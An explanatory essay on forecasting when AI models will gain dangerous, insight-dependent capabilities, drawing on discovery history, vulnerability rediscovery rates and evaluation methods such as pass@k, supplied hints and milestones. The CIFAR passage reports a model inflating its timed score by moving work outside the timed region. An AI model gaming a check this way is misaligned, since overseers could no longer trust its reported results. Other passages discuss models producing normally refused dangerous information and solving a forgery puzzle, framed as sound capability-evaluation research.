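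There had been signs of the flaws in years of published research on timing leaks in processors, and in July 2017 Anders Fogh described a failed attempt to read protected memory by much the same route as Meltdown. His post gave readers good reason to worry, but Horn had already reported the flaws to the chip makers in June, so the clearest public sign appeared after somebody had the idea. The discoveries also weren't fully independent, since the Graz group credited 2016 conversations with Fogh for leading to its own.

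A contrasting case is differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking a cipher by tracking how small differences between messages change as the cipher scrambles them. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990. In 1994, Don Coppersmith of IBM disclosed that the company's designers had known of it in 1974, while working on the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that the US government adopted. They had strengthened the cipher against the attack and, after talking to the National Security Agency, kept it secret. For some 16 years, academic cryptographers could study the finished cipher but did not publish the method.

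Critics also had a sign, since they noticed that the cipher's substitution tables did not look random and that IBM would not explain how it had chosen them. Some misread this as evidence of a hidden weakness, but the choice of tables protected the cipher from an attack that the critics did not know about.

In both cases, the signs look much better in hindsight than they were. Similarly, Shacham could list three earlier steps towards return-oriented programming once the idea was complete. To know whether such steps give useful warning, one would also have to count the promising lines of research that led nowhere, and nobody seems to have done this.

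### How often people rediscover software flaws

Software flaws provide thousands of recorded cases, far more than famous discoveries do. Governments have a practical reason to care about them, because an intelligence agency that keeps a flaw secret in order to use it is betting that nobody else will find it.

Two studies from 2017 reached very different estimates of how often different people find the same software flaw. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report, examined more than 200 flaws that their finders had kept secret. CyberScoop gives the report's estimate as a 5.7% chance per year that someone else will find and disclose a given flaw. At that rate, about 44% of the flaws would be disclosed within a decade. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked at 2,679 records of mostly serious flaws and found that at least two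 parties had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system.

The gap exists mostly because the two teams counted different things. Ablon and Bogart started with a private collection of flaws, which they thought resembled a sophisticated government's arsenal, and measured how often those flaws became public. Herr and colleagues started with flaws reported to software makers, and counted a rediscovery if a different party reported the same flaw before it became public. Reported flaws probably include more that are easy to find, and software makers pay for reports, which draws more people to the same code. Neither method would detect a rediscovery by an attacker who told no one.

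Estimates of rediscovery also depend on record-keeping. Schneier's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* summarised the first version of the Harvard paper, which put the rediscovery rate at 15% to 20% within a year. The estimate fell when the team checked the reports by hand and found that some of the duplicates came from a single person or from Google's own automated testing. For OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, the count was too low. The team found only two rediscoveries among 57 flaws, and the two did not include the most famous one, Heartbleed. That flaw had been in OpenSSL for years when a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher.

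A low rate may mean that flaws are so plentiful that two searchers seldom find the same one, as Herr, Ablon and colleagues (2017) note in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*. It therefore doesn't prove that flaws are hard to find. If two people each find ten flaws at random in a program that has 20, they will have about five in common. If the program has 2,000, they will almost certainly have none in common, although each found ten just as easily.

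These rates also mostly concern single mistakes of familiar kinds rather than new ideas. Herr and colleagues deliberately counted cases in which both parties used the same tool, such as a program that feeds software junk data until it crashes. Finding a flaw that way requires no insight. A new class of attack such as Meltdown is closer to a capability that depends on one key insight, but there are far too few of those to calculate a rate.

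Even for ordinary flaws, no one can predict from an average rate which flaw will come to light next. According to The Intercept (2017), about a quarter of the exploits in the RAND study lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or more. Ablon and Bogart found no pattern in which ones lasted. Severe flaws did not come to light sooner than minor ones, and neither did flaws in more widely available programs.

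### From people to models

The human evidence lends some support to the premise that dangerous capabilities have precursors, but evaluators can't readily use it. Multiple discovery suggests that a field can be ready for an idea, but not who will have the idea or whether they will have it this year or in 20 years. The record also includes only ideas that somebody eventually found.

Some of this evidence should carry over to AI models. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so an idea within reach of one company's model is plausibly within reach of another's. If one model finds a new kind of attack, it would be reasonable to assume that competing models will soon be able to find it too, though nobody can say how soon. The IBM case also shows that the first discoverer may keep quiet, so evaluators who rely on published research could learn of a capability years late.

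Independence carries over less well to AI models. When three research groups find the same flaw, their agreement is informative partly because they have different training and habits. A thousand copies of one model have the same training and will tend to overlook the same things. But a company can run those copies in an afternoon, and they may make more attempts than a small research field makes in years. Merton argued that a scientific genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, who would together have eventually made the same discoveries. A model that makes very many attempts might likewise replace such a group, but only if its attempts differ enough.

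In Metcalfe and Wiebe's experiments, students' own feelings barely predicted which insight puzzles they would solve, so there is little reason to trust a model's forecast of its own insights without testing it. Other solvers' success on the same puzzle did predict whether a student would solve it. Evaluators can collect similar data by giving one problem to many models, but only if at least some of them can already solve it.

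A psychologist can watch each person solve the rope puzzle only once, because that person then knows the answer. Evaluators can have a model start the same problem afresh thousands of times with no memory of earlier attempts, so they can estimate how often it discovers the answer and check whether that rate rises from one model to the next.

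## Whether AI models show signs of an insight before they have it

The simplest sign that a model is close to an insight would be a rare success. If its successor will find an idea in most attempts, the model may already find it in one attempt in a thousand. Evaluators would see this if they ran enough attempts, and they can calculate how many they need for a given success rate.

### Counting rare successes

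If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has a pass@1 of 0.1%, a pass@100 of about 10% and a pass@3,000 of about 95%. Pass@k measures danger better than the average score does when an attacker can make many attempts and easily tell which one worked.

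Evaluators can estimate pass@k from repeated attempts by calculating the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. But if every attempt failed, the estimate is zero for any k up to the number of attempts, whether the model's true success rate is 1 in 1,000 or zero.

A run of failures puts an upper limit on a model's success rate. If the success rate is p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a model fails all n attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 3/n. After a hundred failures, the limit is about 3%, which does not rule out a discovery rate of 1 in 1,000. A model with that rate would fail a hundred times in a row about 90% of the time. It takes about 3,000 failures in a row to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000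 to rule out 1 in 10,000.

Even then, the limit gives less assurance than it seems to, because a model whose success rate is exactly at the limit has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next n attempts. To show that attackers have less than a 5% chance of any success, evaluators would need about sixty failed attempts for every attempt the attackers will make. That many attempts may be feasible for a short question but not for a hacking task that takes hours.

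The rule also assumes that the test attempts resemble the ones that matter. A thousand attempts with one wording of a task measure the rate only for that wording, and another wording might suggest the idea.

### Forecasting from small samples

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate rare events without waiting for them to happen. They studied outputs such as dangerous chemical information, which models usually refuse to give but occasionally do. Their method has five steps:

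1. Collect a sample of queries like those the model will receive in use.
2. For each query, measure the probability that one answer shows the behaviour, rather than recording whether a single answer did.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p).
4. Fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
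5. Extend the line to the rarer queries that would turn up only in a larger sample, and convert the scores back into probabilities.

For example, suppose the best query in ten works once in a million tries, and the best in a hundred works once in 10,000. The line then predicts that the best query in a thousand will work about once in 460 tries, and the best in 10,000 about once in 60. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. Under this theory, the largest values from many distributions follow one of a few patterns.

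The forecast can also give the chance that at least one of many different queries succeeds. The formula is the same as for pass@k, except that each query has its own probability.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous questions. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how well the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would work. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method, and forecasting too low is the dangerous kind of error. Some very large misses raised the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, to a factor of about 50.

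These are good results for such small samples, but the method has important limits when applied to insights. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability that a model would write one particular sentence, which they could calculate directly from the model's word probabilities because they already knew the sentence. When they sampled full answers instead, they needed queries that sometimes worked, so the method would have no data to fit for a model that never produces the idea.

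If evaluators know the insight, they could try the same calculation on a sentence that states it. But a model may become much more likely to write that sentence as it reasons for hours, so the sentence's probability at the start could be a poor predictor of whether the model will write it. Jones and colleagues also studied information that a model had but withheld, and an idea that the model has to work out may not follow the same trend.

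They also assumed that later queries would be like the test queries, but real attackers adapt. They forecast what the same model would do over more attempts, not when its successor will find the idea.

### Forecasting the next model

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried to predict when larger models would start to do better than chance at a task on which all the smaller models performed at chance level. They found that fine-tuning on examples of the task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that using more examples makes it appear in even weaker ones.

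They took saved versions of a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) from different points in its training, and fine-tuned each one on different numbers of examples. They then fitted a curve relating the number of examples to the point at which the ability appeared. By extending the curve back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, they predicted when an ordinary model without fine-tuning would acquire the ability.

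They checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on four standard tests. All four predictions came close. When they left out the stronger of the small models to see how early they could have made a good prediction, the lead varied by task:

| Test | Lead, as a multiple of training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 |
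| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 |

A developer that trained its next model with ten times the compute would therefore get no warning on any of the four. Snell and colleagues also forecast that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at around 325 billion parameters, but they had no model of that size to test the forecast.

The method suits skills better than insights. Thousands of school mathematics problems use much the same skills, so fine-tuning on some of them improves performance on the rest. An attack that depends on one idea doesn't have thousands of similar problems to train on, and fine-tuning a model on the idea itself would give it the answer. Evaluators could instead fine-tune on other insights from the same field, such as past discoveries of new kinds of software flaw. That might show whether the model is close to making discoveries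 of that kind, but Snell and colleagues did not try anything like this.

They do point out that prediction is much easier once a model scores above chance. OpenAI had forecast some abilities that met this condition across a thousandfold increase in compute. So even a tiny measurable rate of finding the insight is much more useful for forecasting than a rate of zero.

### Progress inside the network

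A network can also make progress that doesn't show in its answers. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to tell whether the number of ones in a few secret positions of a string of bits is odd or even. If there are three secret positions, a network that has identified only two of them can predict the answer no better than a coin toss.

During training, the networks' error typically stayed flat for a long time and then dropped sharply, although their internal weights had been moving steadily towards the secret positions all along. A blind search that finally got lucky would produce a similar drop, but it would also succeed early in a few runs, and Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes in a million runs. Someone waiting for a rare early success would therefore have had no warning of the drop, even though there was plenty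 in the weights for anyone who knew which ones to watch.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* what such hidden progress can consist of. They trained a small network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, using 30% of the possible sums. It soon memorised those sums but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it abruptly began to get nearly all of the rest right, a pattern known as grokking.

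Nanda and colleagues examined the trained network's calculations and found that it had learned to turn each number into a rotation and add the rotations. They then took earlier versions of the network, removed the parts of the calculation that used rotations, and measured how much worse each version did on the memorised sums. The damage grew steadily from about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, while the intact network's scores on both memorised and new sums barely changed. Its score on new sums jumped only afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.

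This method has a weakness as a warning system because Nanda and colleagues had to know the finished solution before they could measure progress towards it. They also wrote that they had no way to predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reports that researchers still typically build such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier versions of the model.

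Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, went further and forecast when an ability would appear. The ability was copying a pattern from earlier in a text, so that a model that has seen "A B" predicts B when A comes up again. Researchers already knew that a component that looks back at the previous word forms first. In 30 small networks that differed only in their random starting point, the time when this component formed predicted almost perfectly which networks would learn to copy sooner. It gave warning about 15% of the training run in advance. Howe then applied the same rule, unchanged, to 20 networks of two new kinds, and it gave the right time range for 19.

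The networks' internals gave useful warning of the full ability, but early improvements in their copying behaviour did not indicate when it would arrive.

Howe also tried to make the rule fail. In an artificial language where looking back at the previous word was useful for other reasons, the component formed in ten networks that could never learn to copy, and the rule gave a false alarm for all ten. Checking for early signs of copying as well as the component removed the false alarms. A necessary part of an ability may exist for years without the rest. The work covers small models and one well-understood ability. A new kind of cyberattack would be very different, because nobody could list its parts beforehand.

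### Supplying a missing piece

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the closest internal equivalent to telling a model an insight. They studied language models of five sizes, with ten copies of each that had different random starting points. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, a model's probability of giving the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved version and the next.

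The model's performance jumped when it learned which parts of the text to attend to. Baherwani and colleagues copied this attention pattern from the version just after the jump into the version just before it. The earlier version then recovered most of the missing performance, so it could already do the rest of the task. It lacked one thing, or a small group of things, since the attention pattern was spread over several components.

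These jumps came at different times in different copies, and some of the smallest models never made them. Larger models made them earlier on average, and a larger share of them succeeded. The timing for any one model looks random, so an evaluator with a single copy of a large model can't see this trend.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that models from several families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, acquired a set of skills in much the same order, even when their training data differed. For skills made up of simpler ones, the models' internal representations could be used to predict progress on a task without testing the models on it. This supports the idea that dangerous abilities have precursors, although a skill made up of known parts is easier to anticipate than an insight.

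Internal signs can also make a model look more capable than it is. According to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), early in training a network may hold information that it can't yet use in its answers. This gap largely closes later in training, so it matters more for forecasts based on small or briefly trained models than for tests of a finished model.

These experiments concern what a network learns during training. An insight during a hacking attempt is different, because the model's weights don't change while it works. How often the model finds such an insight presumably depends on abilities formed in training, which may show hidden progress. But nobody has shown that measurements inside a large model can predict when it will find a particular hard idea.

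### What newer models find that older ones missed

Comparisons between generations of models are less precise but address the question more directly. One such comparison used the CIFAR speedrun, a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on a standard set of small pictures as fast as possible, using a single graphics chip. The record was 1.98 seconds. Claude Fable 5 and two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each made five attempts, with up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt and no internet access.

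The older models could not improve on the record. Starting from an earlier and slower solution, they mostly shortened the training schedule and adjusted settings. Fable introduced a new idea, training on shrunken pictures first and full-size ones later. Its best run took 1.828 seconds, an improvement of 7.6%.

People had long used the idea in speedruns on larger images, but it was missing from the published solutions for CIFAR. Although its effect was modest, it has most of the marks of an insight, since it is short to state, easy to check and evidently was not obvious to the people who had worked on the record.

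Fable used some form of the idea in four of its five runs, and neither older model used it in any of its five. With so few runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on each older model's rate is about 45%, so the comparison shows that the rate rose but not whether it started near zero.

The older models had also come closer to the insight than their scores suggest. Both considered shrinking the pictures but didn't try it. Opus listed it as a possible improvement, then wrongly concluded that a known solution already worked that way. Someone reading those transcripts could have found the idea a generation early, but only by picking it out from the other suggestions. A discovery rate can therefore measure either how often a model mentions an idea or how often it recognises that the idea is worth pursuing, and the older models' two rates differed.

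The contest's automatic timing overstated Fable's improvement on the record. It showed 22%, but much of this came from tricks such as moving work outside the timed part of the run. The audited improvement was 7.6%.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) reports a larger experiment with a less encouraging result for novelty. The company ran 18 models 153 times on another contest, to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible. Some runs lasted more than a week. The models started from a solution that took 3,290 steps. They knew that a better method existed but had no internet access. The best human solution took 2,600 steps.

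| Model | Best result, in steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the ideas that worked all resembled published ones. Most models found similar ideas. The better models got better results from them because they repeated borderline experiments, retried ideas that had failed under other conditions and dropped changes that had stopped helping. Grok 4.5 twice lost a good idea because of its own programming errors.

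Prime Intellect could not tell whether the lack of novelty came from the contest or from a limit on the models. Either way, the results are not reassuring about capabilities that depend on one insight, because execution improved greatly from one model to the next while originality barely seemed to change. If that continues, models will lack only the idea for a growing number of dangerous tasks.

According to Times Higher Education, more than 40 researchers let a "society" of 936 AI agents choose their own hypotheses within broad themes for 12 weeks, and the agents produced 936 studies. In a blind comparison, the agents' papers scored higher than recent human papers for rigour and clarity but lower for novelty and significance. About 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers.

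If the 20% rate holds for all the studies, the agents introduced nearly 190 new things in three months. Most were probably small, and a paper can count as new without containing anything hard to find. Part of the gap between 20% and 89% may reflect the agents' choice of topics, since without human direction they tended to make small variations on existing tests. The 20% figure is therefore better evidence of what agents choose to work on than of whether they could find one particular idea if asked to look for it.

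Ratings of novelty are also unreliable before anyone has tried the ideas. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. When experts carried out both sets of ideas, the model's advantage disappeared and reviewers preferred the human projects.

### A puzzle with visible steps

The best evidence that earlier models can show signs of an insight that only later models reach comes from the security company Irregular. Its *Evaluating GPT-5.2 Thinking* describes a code-breaking puzzle that the company invented for its tests. The solver has to forge digital signatures made with an unusual mathematical scheme. The key insight is that the scheme is a disguised form of a more familiar problem, and that a known method can solve that problem within the two minutes allowed.

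Successive models got further:

- Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 did not recognise what kind of mathematics the puzzle used.
- o1 recognised the type of problem but decided that no one could solve it in the time available.
- o4-mini and GPT-5 identified the mathematical structure after many turns and also gave up on the final calculation.
- GPT-5.1-Codex-Max usually found the weakness but could not build a working attack.
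- GPT-5.2 Thinking solved it.

Every model before GPT-5.2 would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail test, but Irregular's account of their failures shows roughly step-by-step progress. GPT-5 mainly lacked the insight. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model before GPT-5.2, had the key idea but failed mainly in execution. GPT-5.2, which completed the solution, had the whole idea by turn 21 and took about 400 more turns to get specialised software working.

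This evidence is limited. Irregular describes some of the runs but does not report rates, and the models came from two companies, so the results do not cleanly track progress from one model to the next. More importantly, Irregular designed the puzzle and knew every step of the solution. Without that knowledge, o1's remark that the problem was impossible would have looked like a sound judgement rather than a sign of progress.

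The successful run cost less than $20. At that price, 3,000 attempts would cost less than $60,000. A large developer could easily afford that for one important task, but perhaps not for every task it worries about.

### Can a smooth rise stay out of sight?

There is good reason to think discovery rates rise smoothly. Larger models acquire abilities more reliably, different models acquire them in a similar order, and models make partial progress on Irregular's puzzle well before they solve it. If an idea depends on many small abilities that each improve with training, the chance of finding it is unlikely to jump from zero to near certainty.

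But a smooth rise does not guarantee a warning. A pass-or-fail test can make gradual progress look like a sudden jump, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves for any smooth score with a threshold. For discovery rates, the number of attempts sets something like a threshold. Suppose that the rate rises tenfold with each generation of models, that evaluators make 100 attempts, and that users together make 100,000:

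| Discovery rate | Chance that evaluators see the idea | Chance that users get the idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |

Although the rise is perfectly regular, users would probably get the idea three model generations before evaluators would. This early access would matter only if a user could recognise the idea and carry it out, or had a model do both.

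The success rate can also rise much faster than the abilities behind it. In the earlier example, a model that needs four small ideas and has a one in ten chance of finding each will find all four once in 10,000 attempts. If its chance of finding each idea rises fivefold, to one in two, it will find all four once in 16 attempts, which is 625 times as often. Evaluators who tested only the whole task might see no successes until they were nearly routine, but testing the four ideas separately would show the improvement earlier.

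Barak and colleagues' networks are harder to reconcile with the smooth view, since not even a million runs contained an early success. Their problem was extreme, designed so that partial knowledge would be worthless, and the result concerned training rather than a search for ideas. In most real problems, partial understanding helps at least a little. Still, the result shows that rare successes need not precede common ones.

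On balance, the evidence suggests that the rate at which models find an insight rises fairly smoothly, but is too low for ordinary tests to detect during much of that rise. None of these studies tracked the discovery rate of one hard insight over several generations of models with enough attempts to show how the rate changes. The CIFAR comparison comes closest, with five runs per model.

The signs that worked best all required someone to know the answer already. Irregular had written the solution, so it could see GPT-5's progress, and Howe knew which component to watch. When people know an idea that the model hasn't found, evaluators can therefore look for partial progress, or tell the model the idea and see how much of the task it can then complete.

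## Ways of supplying the missing insight in a test

In an insight-supplied test, evaluators tell the model the insight and compare its results with those it gets unaided on the same task. If it succeeds much more often with the insight, many of its unaided failures came from not finding it.

Ordinary tests deliberately withhold the missing insight. METR (2024) advised evaluators to sort a model's failures by how easy they would be to fix. If a model fails because it lacks general advice, such as how its tools work, the failure is spurious and evaluators should correct it. If it lacks a hint that applies only to one task, the failure is real and should normally stand. METR called its recommendations informed guesses, and this one makes sense for measuring what a model can do alone. But under this rule, a model that needs only a one-sentence hint gets the same score as a model that would fail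 even with much more help.

### Designing the test

The CIFAR speedrun is a harmless example. Evaluators might want to know whether Claude Opus 4.8 could have beaten the record if someone had told it Claude Fable 5's idea of starting with shrunken images.

Testers first need a task that somebody has already solved, with a solution that a program can check and that was not in the model's training data. Memorised solutions spoil hinted runs as well as unaided ones, because a hint may remind the model of a whole solution it has seen. Success is then weak evidence of how well the model can work from an idea. METR tried to write tasks with no solutions on the public web, and also recommended filtering them out of training data.

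Next, the evaluators have to isolate the insight. They could take Fable's winning program, switch off the shrunken pictures and see whether the rest still beats the record. If it does, the pictures were not the key insight. If any one of several ideas would be enough, as with the Jacobian counterexample, each needs its own hint. If a solution needs several ideas together, the hint has to contain them all.

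The evaluators then write the insight down at several levels of detail:

| Level | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The goal, the tools and the current record-holding program |
| 1 | "Consider changing the pictures as training goes on." |
| 2 | "Train on shrunken pictures first and full-size ones later." |
| 3 | The same sentence, with the sizes to use and when to switch |
| 4 | The finished program |

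Level 2 supplies the insight. Level 3 also supplies some of the execution, because choosing the sizes takes experiments that the model would otherwise have to run.

Finally, the evaluators run the model many times at each level, with the same tools and budget and no memory of earlier runs. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends a suitable baseline, a specific type of analysis and a pilot study. Here the baseline is level 0, and a pilot would show whether the model misreads any of the hints.

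Small differences between levels can easily be luck. Suppose the evaluators make 30 runs without the hint and 30 with it, and the model succeeds three times, all with the hint. If the hint did nothing, all three successes would still fall in the hinted half about 12% of the time. If every unaided run failed, six hinted runs would have to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

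### What else a hint gives away

A hint nearly always conveys more than the insight. For example, it suggests that the task has a solution. o1 gave up on Irregular's code-breaking puzzle as impossible. Telling it that the puzzle was solvable might have kept it working, even though that message would not have included any insight.

A hint can also include where to look, which is more a fact than an idea, or the order of the steps, which is planning and therefore part of execution. A hint that includes working code may leave the model almost nothing to do. If the model succeeds with such a hint, the evaluators can't tell which part of it helped.

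They can find out by adding control conditions. The invented figures below show how often four models might succeed. Each model fails without help for a different reason.

| Text supplied | Lacks the insight | Lacks skill | Gives up too early | Needs only a direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Irrelevant hint | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Vague hint | 5% | 0% | 55% | 50% |
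| The insight | 60% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Full solution | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

An irrelevant hint is a true statement about the subject that does not help with the task, such as a remark about where the CIFAR pictures come from. It should be about as long as the real hint and introduced in the same way, so that both are equally likely to make the model keep working. Without this control, evaluators could mistake a model that stops too early for one that lacks the insight.

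A vague hint, like the one at level 1, suggests where to look without stating the idea. If the model does nearly as well with the hint as with the insight, it was already close to finding the idea on its own, and an attacker would not need to know the idea to get it from the model.

Giving the model the full solution checks the test itself. If the model still fails, the tools may be broken or the model may be unable to follow long instructions, so its failure with the insight alone would be hard to interpret.

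When a hint includes a plan as well as the key idea, evaluators can also run a control that gives the model all the routine steps but leaves out the idea. If this helps as much as the full hint, the model needed help with planning rather than with the insight.

These controls can be inexpensive. If each run cost as much as GPT-5.2's successful run on Irregular's puzzle, 30 runs in each of five conditions would cost less than $3,000. Testing a task that takes days or needs a laboratory would cost far more.

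### Starting the model partway through

Other methods supply finished work or an expert's judgement instead of a written hint. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used several of them in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), where they wanted to estimate very low success rates. They began with end-to-end runs, in which the model attempts the whole task and the estimate is simply

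P(success) ≈ number of successes / number of runs

If no run succeeded, they divided the task into milestones, intermediate results that the agent must reach in a fixed order. They tested each milestone separately and multiplied the results:

P(success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(Mₙ given Mₙ₋₁)

To test the third milestone, for example, they started the agent as if it had already completed the first two, using work from a human-written "golden" solution.

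This method can supply an insight without anyone stating it. If the key idea belongs to the second milestone, an agent that starts at the third benefits from both the idea and the work of applying it. A very low score on the second milestone followed by high scores on the rest would suggest that the second contains a gate. These scores would not show whether the gate is an insight or a skill, because the golden solution supplies both.

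Testing milestones separately gives a more precise estimate of a low success rate. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent has a 1 in 20 chance of passing each, so it completes the task one time in 400. In 100 end-to-end runs, the evaluators have about a 78% chance of seeing no successes, and about 95 of the runs fail at the first milestone and give no information about the second. If they test each milestone 100 times, they can expect about five successes at each. In a simulation of this example, the variance of the end-to-end estimate was 9.5 times that of the milestone estimate.

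In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) showed that milestones never increase the variance as long as the agent must pass them in order. Their proof uses an approximate formula for the variance of a product, but the result also holds with the exact formula.

Testers can use milestones to estimate an agent's success rate even if it never passes one. On the "Implement paper" task, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones. Phuong and colleagues initially assumed that every success rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After ten failures, this assumption gives an average rate of 1 in 12 for each milestone, or about 1 in 20,700 for all four. They reported an upper bound below 1 in 2,700 for the chance of success in a single complete attempt.

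An agent may get more than one attempt, however. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what the same forty failures imply about an agent that keeps trying, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the forty failures support the claim that its chance of finishing is below 1% for up to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, they support that claim for only ten attempts. Someone who has obtained a password still has it when the next step fails, so ten will often be the more realistic figure.

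Both figures also depend on the assumption that the agent does at least as well from the prepared starting points as from any position it reaches by itself. Nobody has tested this for the Gemini runs, and there is reason to doubt it in general.

### How accurate milestone estimates are

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on ten tasks easy enough for ordinary runs to measure the success rate directly. The tasks involved writing and running short programs, solving puzzles and doing calculations, mostly with GPT-4o and sometimes with the older GPT-3.5. They ran each task end to end 100 times and each milestone 100 times. They started each milestone from one of the model's own successful attempts at the previous one, instead of from a human's golden solution.

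When they counted a run as successful only if the model passed every milestone in order, the milestone estimates were good. The measured rate fell within the estimate's 97.5% interval on nine of the ten tasks. But when they graded only the final answer, which is what matters if the task is an attack, the measured rate was above the interval on seven of the ten. On two of the seven it was less than two percentage points above, which could be chance. Other gaps were much larger:

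| Task | Milestone estimate | Top of its interval | Measured rate, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freon volume | 56% | 65% | 91% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39% | 48% | 79% |
| Food sales | 77% | 84% | 95% |
| Secret Santa | 32% | 40% | 48% |

The estimates were too low because the models often reached the answer another way. They could skip a milestone, guess its result, or solve a problem in different units from the ones the task's designers expected. An estimate based on one route leaves out successes by other routes, which is a serious weakness when the concern is insights, since an insight is often a new route. The method works better on tasks with only one sensible order, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, where the agent has to download the software, create the wallet and then generate an address.

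The choice of starting point can also change the estimate by a factor of about 40. On one task, only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, all with poor work, and continuing from that work gave an estimated overall success rate of 0.1%. Starting the second milestone from a human's solution instead raised the estimate to 4.3%. The measured rate was 1%, but it comes from a single success in 100 runs, so it's too imprecise to show which estimate was closer.

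### Expert help, measured in bits

For a milestone the agent never passed, Phuong and colleagues used a method called expert best-of-N. Each time the agent acts, it produces N possible next steps. The evaluators sort these from most to least probable according to the model, and an expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the agent has received.

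Phuong and colleagues measured this help in expert bits. In information theory, identifying an event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits. They assigned the i-th option on the list a probability of 1/(i(i+1)), so choosing it takes log₂(i(i+1)) bits. These probabilities add up to one over an endless list because each equals 1/i − 1/(i+1).

| Option the expert picks | Cost in bits | Effect on the estimated success rate |
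|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | divides it by 2 |
| 2nd | 2.6 | divides it by 6 |
| 4th | 4.3 | divides it by 20 |
| 10th | 6.8 | divides it by 110 |

The bits add up over the task, and the estimate for the whole task is

P(success) ≈ 1/(i₁(i₁+1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂+1)) × … = 2^(−total bits)

If an expert picks the first option three times and the fourth option once, the total is 7.3 bits and the estimate is 1 in 160.

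Even the first option counts as one bit of help. If a step is so easy that any option would do, the expert contributes nothing, but the formula still halves the estimated success rate. Ten such steps would give an estimate of 1 in 1,024 for a task that the model might complete nearly every time. Højmark and colleagues tested a task almost this simple, in which the model submitted the number 1, doubled it, submitted the result and so on through eight milestones. GPT-3.5 succeeded in 96% of its runs, but the expert method gave an estimate of 0.4%, the result of halving eight times.

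No other formula for turning total bits into success rates can fix this, because two tasks with the same number of bits can have very different success rates. Adding enough trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to an easy task with few bits raises its total to that of a hard task with many, but hardly changes its success rate.

A better correction would compare how likely the model was to take a step alone with how likely it was to take it with the expert's guidance. For a trivial step the two are nearly equal, so the estimate should barely change. In the tests by Højmark and colleagues, the expert estimates were too low on all ten tasks and had little relation to the measured rates. The researchers had left out guided runs that failed, which should have raised the estimates.

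Expert bits may still help evaluators locate an insight if they look at each step separately. Suppose a task has 40 easy steps at one bit each and one hard step where the expert needs the tenth option. The hard step contributes only about 15% of the total bits, but it stands out in a list of bits per step.

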